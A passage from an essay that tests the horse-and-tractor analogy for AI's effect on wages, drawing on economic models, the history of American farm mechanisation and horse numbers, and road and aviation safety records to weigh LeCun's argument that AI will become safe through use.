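|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 58% | 8% |
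| 5 | 74% | 11% |
| 3 | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 147% | 21% |

Wages rise only if σ is below 1/a, which is 3 here. Tabarrok therefore needs to show more than that AI is an imperfect substitute for people, because at an elasticity of 5 it is clearly imperfect and wages still fall by a quarter unless capital or technology grows. His figure of just under 2 would be low enough, but it measures how readily employers substitute one group of people for another. The elasticity between people and AI could be lower, as he expects, or it could rise as AI improves at tasks it now does badly.

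*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds separate thresholds for the wage and for labour's share of income. Labour's share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, even where wages rise.

The history of horses fits Tabarrok's first difference less well than he thinks. He says engines were roughly 100 times better than horses at all their tasks. That may describe a late tractor, but early ones could do only part of a horse's work. The tractor in the farmer's example is imperfect too, since it is worth five horses at ploughing and ten at hauling. Suppose a new model hauls 100 ton-miles a day but ploughs no faster. Each acre the horse ploughs now frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10, so the horse has become more productive simply because the tractor improved. But if the price of haulage falls by more than half, the horse still earns less than before.

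Tabarrok accepts that this could happen to people if AI made the things they produce so abundant that prices fell faster than workers' productivity rose. He would also worry if AI stopped getting more intelligent while robots improved a great deal, because AI and people would then have more similar strengths. The worst case he describes is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence, which takes many jobs without making the economy much richer.

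### Whether the new capital helps people

His second difference is meant to explain why productivity will rise fast enough. Food has become far cheaper, yet farmers still make a good living because their equipment lets each of them grow much more. The number of workers has also multiplied over the past two centuries, and people are the closest thing to perfect substitutes for one another. Wages still rose because capital and technology grew faster than the workforce.

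This works if the new capital is of a kind that people use. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, analyses the choice between equipment for workers and fully automatic machines, which the LessWrong essay also models. With the exponent again at one third, a fourfold improvement in the automatic machines halves the wage unless people's own productivity doubles. The wage falls because investment goes to those machines instead of to workers' equipment, just as a farmer who can buy a tractor won't spend the money on a better harness.

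Trammell also finds a mistake in the pessimists' argument that nobody would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do that much valuable work, the power company can charge a lot for it. The robot does push the wage down in one employer's office. Across the whole economy, he shows, adding robots that are perfect substitutes for people may leave wages unchanged, as long as nothing else is scarce. Wages reliably fall only if each extra robot leaves the others less land or other resources to work with. He considers this effect weak at present, because a relatively small share of output goes to pay for natural resources.

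### What recent research says about wages

Economists who study full automation agree more about labour's share of income than about wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review several strands of research and conclude that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and reduce labour's share. Wages would be a shrinking share of a fast-growing output, so they could rise or fall.

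In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful result about wages. He assumes that AI can do all work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power. A worker is then worth the computing power that her work saves, just as the horse was worth a fifth of a tractor's day. Her wage is positive but stops growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. The work of several billion brains would be a negligible fraction of that total, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

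Yet he proves that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, their move couldn't increase total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as their old wages. The result applies to workers as a group, and some can still lose badly, especially if AI suddenly learns their last remaining task.

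Restrepo notes that the proof depends on people and computing power being the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, it has to compete with the AI economy for that land. A herd of horses could have gone on living as before if it had owned its pasture, but the pasture belonged to farmers, who found better uses for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help increase the supply of land and energy too, and because people own the land.

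Historical evidence favours the optimists, but it comes from economies that needed workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. They estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced labour's share. They also estimate that a further fall would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they studied.

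Their model also implies that this stops at some point. The wage peaks at an intermediate labour share, then falls towards zero as the share does. Their data cannot show what happens when capital no longer needs workers, since they put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), notes that most other estimates are well below one. The outcome can also depend heavily on whether automation brings new kinds of work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks for people roughly balance the automated ones, and at about 40 per cent if there are no new tasks.

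So far there is no sign of a collapse in employment. The share of prime-age Americans with a job is close to its record high, according to a summary of *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. This is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it is weaker evidence about the next twenty years, since horse numbers also held up for years after the car arrived.

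### What the owners will buy

Tabarrok's third difference is in how the people who gain spend their money. Engines made farmers and passengers richer, but they spent little of the extra money on anything a horse could provide. He argues that the owners of AI will want things that people make or do. Google made research much cheaper, and people spend the savings mostly on other things, such as restaurants and healthcare.

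In the wage model, buyers now spend around two thirds of their money on human work. If output grows 4.6-fold and the number of workers stays the same, that share can fall to about 14 per cent before wages drop below their old level. So human work could become a small part of the economy without wages falling, provided the economy grows enough.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for human company can keep wages growing. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. It might need enormous amounts of computing power to make up for not being human, but the cost of that power would cap what a human therapist could charge. His argument fails wherever buyers refuse a machine at any price, as chess audiences do, but such audiences support very few players. Tabarrok worries that if people came to spend most of their lives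 in virtual worlds, AI might produce the status goods they wanted most, and human workers would not receive that spending.

### People whose only asset is their labour

Ownership is a real difference between people and horses, and even RethinkX accepts it, though it puts workers in the horses' position. In *Life after work*, written for their automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to be much better off because they will have other income, such as returns on investments.

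The wage model gives a rough idea of how much a person would have to own to break even. In the case where AI is a perfect substitute and capital is fixed, the wage falls to 46 per cent of its old level, while the economy becomes almost five times as productive. If people own the AI systems in proportion to their other wealth, and the systems cost nothing to build or run, someone with average wealth ends up with 4.6 times her old income. Someone with about 9 per cent of the average breaks even, because her returns make up for the lost wages. Someone with no wealth loses more than half her income.

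Many people are in that last position. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of the wealth. On average, each person in that half therefore has about a tenth of the mean holding, barely enough to break even in the calculation above. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, usually their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City isn't used to make chips or robots, so Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little value from automation.

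Trammell and Patel also explain why this matters more with full automation. When the rich saved and invested, they helped workers too, because having more hammers made workers more valuable and each extra hammer less valuable. If machines can work without people, that correction disappears. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

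People without capital would therefore depend on somebody giving them a share. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest following the model of Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a public fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaskans voted for the fund by two to one. The dividend, $1,884 per resident in 2014, is too small to live on. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns similarly. Like Leontief's answer, both ideas depend on voters keeping their power.

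They would also do little for people in countries that own few of the machines. Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years by importing equipment and employing underused workers more productively. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once equipment no longer needs workers. A garment worker in Bangladesh might lose her job to machines in another country, and she has no vote on how that country shares out the profits.

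## What happened to the horses between 1900 and 1960

Pessimists and optimists both appeal to the history of the horse, usually citing one or two striking figures. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives the fullest account of how American farmers replaced their horses with tractors, based on farm censuses, price series and the breeding records of several states. Its evidence supports the pessimists' main premise, but the replacement took longer than Jones says.

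### Machines that made work for horses

For most of the nineteenth century, better machines meant more work for horses. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway looked like an exception, since it left only one of the 29 daily coaches on its route. According to an 1832 account in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*, the coaches lost because they took four hours and charged ten shillings for an inside seat, while the train took an hour and three quarters and charged five. The remaining coach mostly carried parcels.

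Coaches that ran alongside a railway had little future, and the towns that served them suffered too. Doncaster had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years with a railway. But local traffic, including trips to and from the stations, needed more horses. London had 600 horse-drawn omnibuses in 1839 and 1,300 in 1850. As the number of horses in English transport quadrupled, drivers and carters gained as well. Until after 1891, road transport employed more than twice as many people as the railways. The Victorian Web quotes Anne Norton Greene, who called this a "symbiosis between steam and horses".

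Canals had also brought horses more freight to pull, although it's hard to say whether more horses worked on the canal routes than had worked on the nearby roads. The number of horses in England as a whole kept growing.

### What the first tractors couldn't do

Engines also posed little threat to American farm horses at first. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) treats 1910 as a year before the tractor, because farmers were using only about 1,000 petrol tractors. Manufacturers had built some 58,000 steam traction engines by then, but these were so heavy that farmers could use them only for threshing and for ploughing hard, dry ground.

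Lighter tractors followed, most successfully the Fordson in 1917, but they still did only part of the work. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that an ordinary tractor could do 77 per cent of the field operations in growing wheat and similar grains, but 38 per cent in row crops such as corn. Most of the remaining work in row crops was cultivating, which means driving between the rows to kill weeds while the crop is growing.

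A corn farmer could run the whole farm with five or six horses, but he needed four to six for the jobs a tractor couldn't do. If he bought a tractor, he would still have to feed nearly all his horses. The number of horses on a farm depended on the busiest job that still needed them, so a machine that does 38 per cent of the work may replace hardly any of the workers.

### What the general-purpose tractor changed

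International Harvester built about 200 of its general-purpose tractor, the Farmall, in 1924, the year before its wide release. It stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit their rows, so they could use it to cultivate as well as to plough.

It was also among the first tractors with a power take-off, a turning shaft that carries power from the engine to the implement behind. Before that, White explains, a towed machine took its power from one of its own wheels as it rolled. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932. They reduced the vibration that wore out engines, and let farmers use tractors for hauling, which had been horse work, and for driving between scattered fields. In 1938, 95 per cent of new American tractors had rubber tyres.

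Farmers switched to the new design quickly, and general-purpose models rose from 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 per cent in 1940. From 1934 International Harvester also sold a smaller version for farmers with only one horse or mule, many of them in the South. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

Most farms had them all the same, as the census figures that Olmstead and Rhode collected show.

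| Share of US farms with | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Both | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| A tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

In 1940, four out of five farmers with a tractor still kept work animals. Many of the farmers with neither probably paid a neighbour to plough for them. The share of farms that had switched entirely to tractors was 13.6 per cent along the Pacific coast, compared with 0.3 per cent in the states from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi.

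### Separating design from price and farm size

It's difficult to work out why tractors spread, because the possible causes affected each other. A large farm had more use for a tractor, but farmers who bought one often took on more land to keep it busy. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. Olmstead and Rhode therefore estimated two equations together, using figures for 48 states at eight dates from 1920 to 1959:

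log T = 0.80 log S + other influences on buying tractors

log S = 0.24 log T + other influences on farm size

T is the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without one, and S is the cropland harvested per farm. Telling the two effects apart requires a variable in each equation that affects its outcome directly and the other outcome only indirectly. Olmstead and Rhode used the cost of tractors and petrol, relative to farm wages, in the equation for T, and the cost of land and the date each state was settled in the equation for S.

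In the first equation, a 10 per cent increase in farm size raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8 per cent. Cropland per farm grew by only about half over the period, so larger farms explain roughly 8 per cent of the tractor's spread. Cheaper tractors and fuel explain another 22 per cent, but that share is uncertain because both price estimates are less than one and a half times their standard errors. Year effects, which capture anything that changed in every state at once, account for most of the spread. These changes may include better tractors and farmers' growing familiarity with them.

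Gross tested more sharply whether design mattered by comparing about 1,000 Midwestern counties, some growing mostly wheat and others mostly corn. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the share in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result held when he allowed for farm size, credit, the price of horse and human labour, and government relief. By 1940, farmers in wheat counties were more likely to own a tractor from before 1930, while farmers in corn counties were more likely to own one from after 1935.

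A general fall in tractor prices would have affected wheat and corn farmers alike. The difference in their adoption of tractors makes it much more likely that corn farmers were waiting for a tractor that could do the rest of their work.

### Breeders gave up before farmers did

In their other approach, Olmstead and Rhode treated horses as long-lasting equipment. A farmer might keep working an old horse long after it had stopped making sense to raise a new one. To measure whether raising a new horse was profitable, they divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt to the age of three. If a grown horse sells for $100 and a colt costs $120 to raise, the ratio is 0.83 and the breeder loses money. Economists call the same ratio for factories and machines "Tobin's q".

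The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and breeders quickly began breeding fewer animals. For every lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio, the number of colts relative to the number of horses fell by 7 to 9 per cent. In six important breeding states, owners registered less than a third as many stallions and male donkeys in the mid-1920s as a decade earlier. By 1931 the USDA was warning that farmers were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the population. The average age of a horse or mule rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

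By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers added each year. Yet in 1930 animals still supplied 60 per cent of all pulling power on farms. There was something like the sudden change that Jones describes, but it came around 1920 and was a change in investment. The number of animals fell slowly because a healthy horse could work for many years. For office workers, the number of trainees firms take on would be a better sign of the same pattern than the number of people they employ.

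Falling prices also kept the older horses in use. Tractors made feed cheaper and lowered the price of horses by competing with them. Many studies from the time found that horses and tractors cost about the same to use. Olmstead and Rhode think this is weak evidence of which was better in the long run, because the price of horses was adjusting to that of tractors.

Horse prices fell even where there were hardly any tractors. In the states from Kentucky to Mississippi, 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but a horse already sold for half of what it had in 1920. The market for horses was national, and northern farmers and city firms were getting rid of theirs. Caterpillar's tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to keep them off the local market. The low prices delayed the adoption of tractors in the South, but southern breeders still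 lost money because of tractors, though few of their own customers had one.

### How many disappeared, and when

Jones puts the fall between 1930 and 1950 at 90 per cent, well above what the farm census shows. The LessWrong essay on horse employment puts the fall from the peak at 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The census, in USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* and a companion table by state, gives the following numbers, in millions.

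| Census | Horses | Mules | Together | Fall since 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 25.2 | – |
| 1925 | 16.4 | 5.7 | 22.1 | 12% |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 25% |
| 1935 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 34% |
| 1945 | – | – | 11.6 | 54% |
| 1950 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 70% |
| 1954 | – | – | 4.1 | 84% |
| 1959 | – | – | 3.0 | 88% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of farm horses fell by 60 per cent, as did the combined number of horses and mules. The USDA's yearly estimates, which Csorba uses, show almost the same fall, from 19.1 million horses and mules in 1930 to 7.8 million in 1950.

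Neither series includes horses in towns, mines and forests, but adding them doesn't make Jones's figure right. Only about 380,000 of these horses were left by 1925. Even if there had still been that many in 1930 and none in 1950, the total would have fallen by only about 60 per cent between those years. His figure would be right only if fewer than two million animals were left in 1950.

The essay's figure of 70 per cent is right for horses and mules on farms, but its 85 per cent for 1960 is slightly too low. Olmstead and Rhode put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918, a little above the USDA's older estimate for 1919. By 1960 the number was below 3 million, a fall of about 89 per cent in 42 years. The period closest to Jones's description is the twenty years from 1940, when the number fell by almost 80 per cent.

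Mules lasted longer than horses. *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, dates the horse's peak on farms to 1915 and the mule's to 1925. Most mules worked in the South, where farms were small, labour was cheap and cotton needed a lot of cultivating.

Horses in towns did decline at the speed Jones describes, but earlier. Olmstead and Rhode cite a USDA official's estimates of 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell by 89 per cent in fifteen years, and most of the fall came in the last five. These figures are rougher than the farm census, but even if there were twice as many town horses in 1925 as the official thought, nearly four fifths had gone since 1910. This is probably because most town horses pulled loads along surfaced roads, so a lorry could take over all of their work at once. A farm horse had a dozen jobs, and engineers did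 not build a tractor that could do them all until about 1940.

### Land, feed and slaughter

A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, including 14 million for animals in towns and mines. They used 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. They also switched most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had grazed around 1910 to other uses, mainly grazing cattle.

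Consumers gained from this, but many farmers did not. Farmers used the extra land to grow food for people, which almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices between the wars. Those who had sold oats and hay to city stables also lost that market, and the low feed prices that helped the remaining horses reduced what growers earned.

Slaughter accounted for 6 per cent of the fall in horse and mule numbers in 1940, the year with the least slaughter in Csorba's table, and 49 per cent in 1956. In 1952, slaughterhouses killed more than 357,000 horses and mules, mostly for dog and cat food. From 1940 to 1958, the number on farms fell by 11.4 million, and inspected plants killed about 3.4 million.

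Csorba calculates these percentages by dividing the number of animals slaughtered by the fall in the population from one year to the next. Because farmers were still raising some colts, more animals died than the population fell by, so the share of deaths that took place in inspected plants was lower than his percentages. On the other hand, he doesn't count animals slaughtered in plants without federal inspection. Olmstead and Rhode think that farmers' affection for their old horses slowed the change to tractors.

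### The people who worked with horses

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.4 billion hours of farm work a year. That is the work of 1.7 million people, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms.

A large part of the saving came from no longer having to look after horses. In 1944, farmers spent 760 million fewer hours caring for animals than they had each year around 1920, or roughly 130 fewer hours on each of about six million farms. This was mostly a chore that farmers were glad to lose, and few people would have lost a whole job because of it. Tractor repairs offset about 100 million hours of the saving between 1944 and 1960.

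Steckel and White, who include combine harvesters and cotton pickers, write that mechanisation moved more than eight million workers from farms to other employment. Olmstead and Rhode's percentages imply that total farm employment fell by only about 6.3 million up to 1960, so it is safer to treat the eight million as a rough measure of everyone who left farm work for any reason. By 1954 almost half of all farm operators also had a paid job off the farm, and more than a million of them worked at it for over 200 days a year. Farm earnings stayed well below those in other industries for years, because people left farming more slowly than machines reduced the need for them.

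There is less evidence about people who worked only with horses. The fall in registered stallions shows that many breeders left the business within about ten years, but not what they did next. The Horse Association of America campaigned against the tractor and blamed it for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. New trades did appear. By 1939 tractor makers employed more wage-earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry, and some farmers earned money by ploughing for their neighbours. But these totals don't follow individuals, so they don't show how a stallion keeper of 1915 earned his living in 1925. McKenna's claim that transport as a whole employs more people than before could be true even if most of the old horse workers never found work in it.

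### Which premises hold up

The pessimists are right that the horse's long record of surviving new machines didn't protect it once one machine could do nearly all its work. Growing demand for pulling power didn't protect it either. The total pulling power on American farms rose more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, but by 1960 tractors supplied 97 per cent of it.

Leftover work may be worth very little. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule, often for planting or light cultivating. Two thirds of those farms used their animals on fewer than ten days that year. A mule that worked nine days still had to be fed for 365, so having some work was not enough to cover its upkeep.

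The optimists' main premise fits the period before 1925, when machines that could do only some of the work left horses with plenty to do, often more than before. However, the long coexistence of horses and tractors is weak evidence that people and AI will settle into lasting separate roles. Farms kept horses because tractors lacked certain features and old horses were cheap, and neither condition lasted.

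The general-purpose tractor could easily have come later. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the design, and it survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Gross found no similar programme at Ford or the other leading firms. He estimates that if the tractors of the 1920s had suited corn as well as they suited wheat, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930.

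The horse population later partly recovered. In January 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, about a fifth of the peak number, and people kept almost all of them for recreation.

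## The argument that cars and aeroplanes became safe through use

Someone who fears accidents with AI, or losing control of it, is like an early air passenger or a pedestrian rather than a horse. Optimists expect AI to become far safer, as cars and airliners did. Early cars and airliners were dangerous, and engineers improved them by finding and fixing one fault after another.

### LeCun's jet engine

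Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he says that people who fear an AI takeover are imagining something like an untested transatlantic jet carrying a thousand passengers on its first flight. He says such a flight would be stupid and that AI will not arrive that way. He argues that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, and that designing a reliable turbojet takes expertise, even though anybody can think of hundreds of ways for one to fail.

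LeCun has also compared worries about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, as quoted in NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. On this argument, it is pointless to fear a machine before it exists, because engineers can find and fix its faults once they have built it, but not before.

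LeCun thinks that making AI safe will take effort. He told TIME that designers should build in objectives that a system cannot violate, and that choosing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people. He accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes did, but he denies that they could wipe out humanity. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes LeCun as writing half-jokingly that year that robots could take over only if their designers made many stupid mistakes at once. LeCun compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

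His view has changed little since. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports a talk in Seoul that October, where he said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. Neural networks that recognise images made automatic emergency braking possible, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that these systems, now compulsory in Europe, have cut frontal collisions by 40 per cent. The study he cites supports the idea that AI can make an older machine safer, but it dates from 2015 and covers rear-end crashes and low-speed systems, so it can't measure the effect of the later European rule.

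### Lists of earlier panics

In a 2023 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He argues that such a panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate into hysteria. In a part of the essay reposted in bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), he concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did great good. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) also concludes from history that technology makes lives better.

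Andreessen uses past technologies as a reference class, the set of cases from which a forecast takes its base rate. People have usually exaggerated the dangers of new technologies, which supports the forecast that they will probably exaggerate the dangers of AI. Cars are an exception, since the people who expected them to cause a great many deaths were right. The reference class is much weaker evidence about the worst possible outcome, because nobody would be alive to list a technology that had killed everyone. The list would therefore look the same whether that risk had been tiny or large.

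### Road deaths before and after 1966

FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration, gives American road deaths for every year up to 2024.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 15.77 | 22,194 |
| 1936 | 14.33 | 36,126 |
| 1946 | 9.35 | 31,874 |
| 1956 | 6.05 | 37,965 |
| 1966 | 5.50 | 50,894 |
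| 1976 | 3.25 | 45,523 |
| 1986 | 2.51 | 46,087 |
| 1996 | 1.69 | 42,065 |
| 2006 | 1.42 | 42,708 |
| 2016 | 1.19 | 37,806 |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 39,254 |

The rate fell by 92 per cent in 98 years and has since fallen further, to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The early figures are uncertain. For 1923, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 and FHWA gives 21.02, but both series then fall by more than 90 per cent.

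Much of this improvement came before the federal government had any general power over how companies built cars. Between 1923 and 1961 the rate fell by 77 per cent, or nearly 4 per cent a year, as roads, brakes, tyres and driving improved. That is faster than the average of 2.6 per cent a year between 1966 and 2024, and is good evidence for LeCun's view that people learn from using a machine.

But the improvement stopped in the early 1960s. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and the number of deaths rose by 40 per cent. In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created national safety standards for new cars. By then Americans had been buying petrol cars for about seventy years. FHWA's yearly figures add up to about 1.49 million deaths on American roads between 1900 and 1965.

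Engineers had known for some time how to prevent many of these deaths. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards on its 1956 models, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but most American buyers went without them. Making a machine safe requires learning what makes it dangerous, but someone also has to pay for the change or make the manufacturers pay.

Economists have disagreed about how much the law achieved. The death rate fell by 24 per cent between 1966 and 1973, and then by another 14 per cent in a single year, when an oil shortage and a national speed limit slowed drivers down. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks, but he had only a few years of data. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that car safety technologies had saved about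 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Manufacturers would have adopted some of those technologies without the law, so it did not save all of those lives.

A rate per mile also leaves out how much people drive. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that deaths per mile have fallen by 64 per cent since 1975, but deaths per person by only 44 per cent. More people died on American roads in 2024 than in 1956. Similarly, AI systems could make fewer harmful mistakes per task every year while the total harm grew, because people gave them more tasks.

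### Why flying improved faster

Commercial aviation had about 6.4 fatal accidents per million flights in 1970 and about 0.4 in 2018, according to counts based on the Aviation Safety Network's accident database. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measure the danger as the chance that a passenger who boards a randomly chosen flight will die on it. This measure accounts for how many people on board survive a crash.

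| Period | Boardings for each passenger death | Deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 2.9 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 0.77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 0.13 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 0.07 |

The risk of flying fell by 97 per cent over these years, while the American road death rate fell by about 75 per cent between 1968 and 2022. It helps that airlines employ professional pilots and replace their equipment under supervision. They also learn from crashes in a way that motorists don't, because investigators look for the cause of nearly every one, and an aviation authority can then order every airline to change the same part or stop flying the aircraft. No one could have taken all 94 million vehicles on American roads in 1966 out of use, and most safety improvements reached the roads only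 as people replaced their old cars.

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died during this process of trial and error. LeCun doesn't dispute that people died. His argument holds only if each failure leaves people alive who can learn from it.

### How engineers corrected the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows this kind of learning at its best, and how badly testing can mislead. It flew much higher than older airliners, so its cabin had to hold air at a far higher pressure than the air outside. Each flight stretched the metal skin and then let it relax. De Havilland's engineers loaded sections of the cabin to twice the normal working pressure, and in 1953 one test section lasted through 18,000 pressure cycles.

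BOAC, the British state airline, began carrying passengers in the Comet in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and the inquiry blamed the weather. Another broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35, and BOAC stopped its Comet flights. With little wreckage to study, a committee considered fire the most likely cause, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against it and other possible faults. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people on board, and the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

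The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras and raised most of the aircraft. Italian pathologists had found that victims' lungs had burst, which suggested that the cabin had suddenly lost pressure. At Farnborough, government engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped water in and out to simulate repeated flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failure would leave a tear they could examine, whereas compressed air would have blown the cabin apart. In June 1954 the cabin split at the corner of an opening.

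The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a small crack grow, although no single load is enough to break the metal. Investigators also found signs of fatigue in a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, beside an opening for radio aerials.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights, real or simulated, before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,057 |
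| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The two aircraft failed after 5 and 7 per cent of the number of flights that the company's test section had survived. The official inquiry concluded that the test had caused the difference. The engineers had first loaded the section to twice the working pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in aircraft straight from the factory, which had not been loaded this way.

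De Havilland designed a new version with thicker skin and stronger, rounder openings. In October 1958 the Comet 4 made the first scheduled jet flights across the Atlantic, three weeks ahead of the Boeing 707. Other manufacturers had also learnt from the inquiry.

LeCun is therefore right that engineers find and fix faults, as they did here in under five years. But de Havilland's engineers tested their jet and still drew the wrong conclusion, whereas the engineers LeCun imagines are stupid because they don't test theirs. The first repair after the Elba crash was also wrong. Three aircraft had broken up before anyone knew why, and society could tolerate this only because each loss killed a few dozen people.

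### What people could know before the jet existed

LeCun's date for the turbojet is wrong. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on one in January 1930. But nobody ran a turbojet until 1937, so LeCun could reply that in 1930 there was no engine to make safe.

When Whittle first ran his engine, in April 1937, it kept speeding up after he had closed the fuel valve. Fuel had leaked and collected inside, and his team solved the problem with a drain. Whittle was an excellent engineer, but for a few moments he couldn't turn his engine off, a kind of failure that LeCun treated as a sign of ridiculous design in a 2016 joke. The engine did no lasting harm because it was bolted to a test stand.

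Some of the dangers of jet airliners were foreseeable long before the Comet. August Wöhler had studied fatigue in railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s. In 1948 Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer who had once worked for de Havilland, published *No Highway*, a novel about a scientist who predicts that the tail of a new airliner will break off from metal fatigue. Neither man could have predicted exactly where the Comet would crack. But its makers could have learned from their work to fatigue-test a cabin that had not already been strained, which would have been enough to reveal the danger before the aircraft carried passengers.

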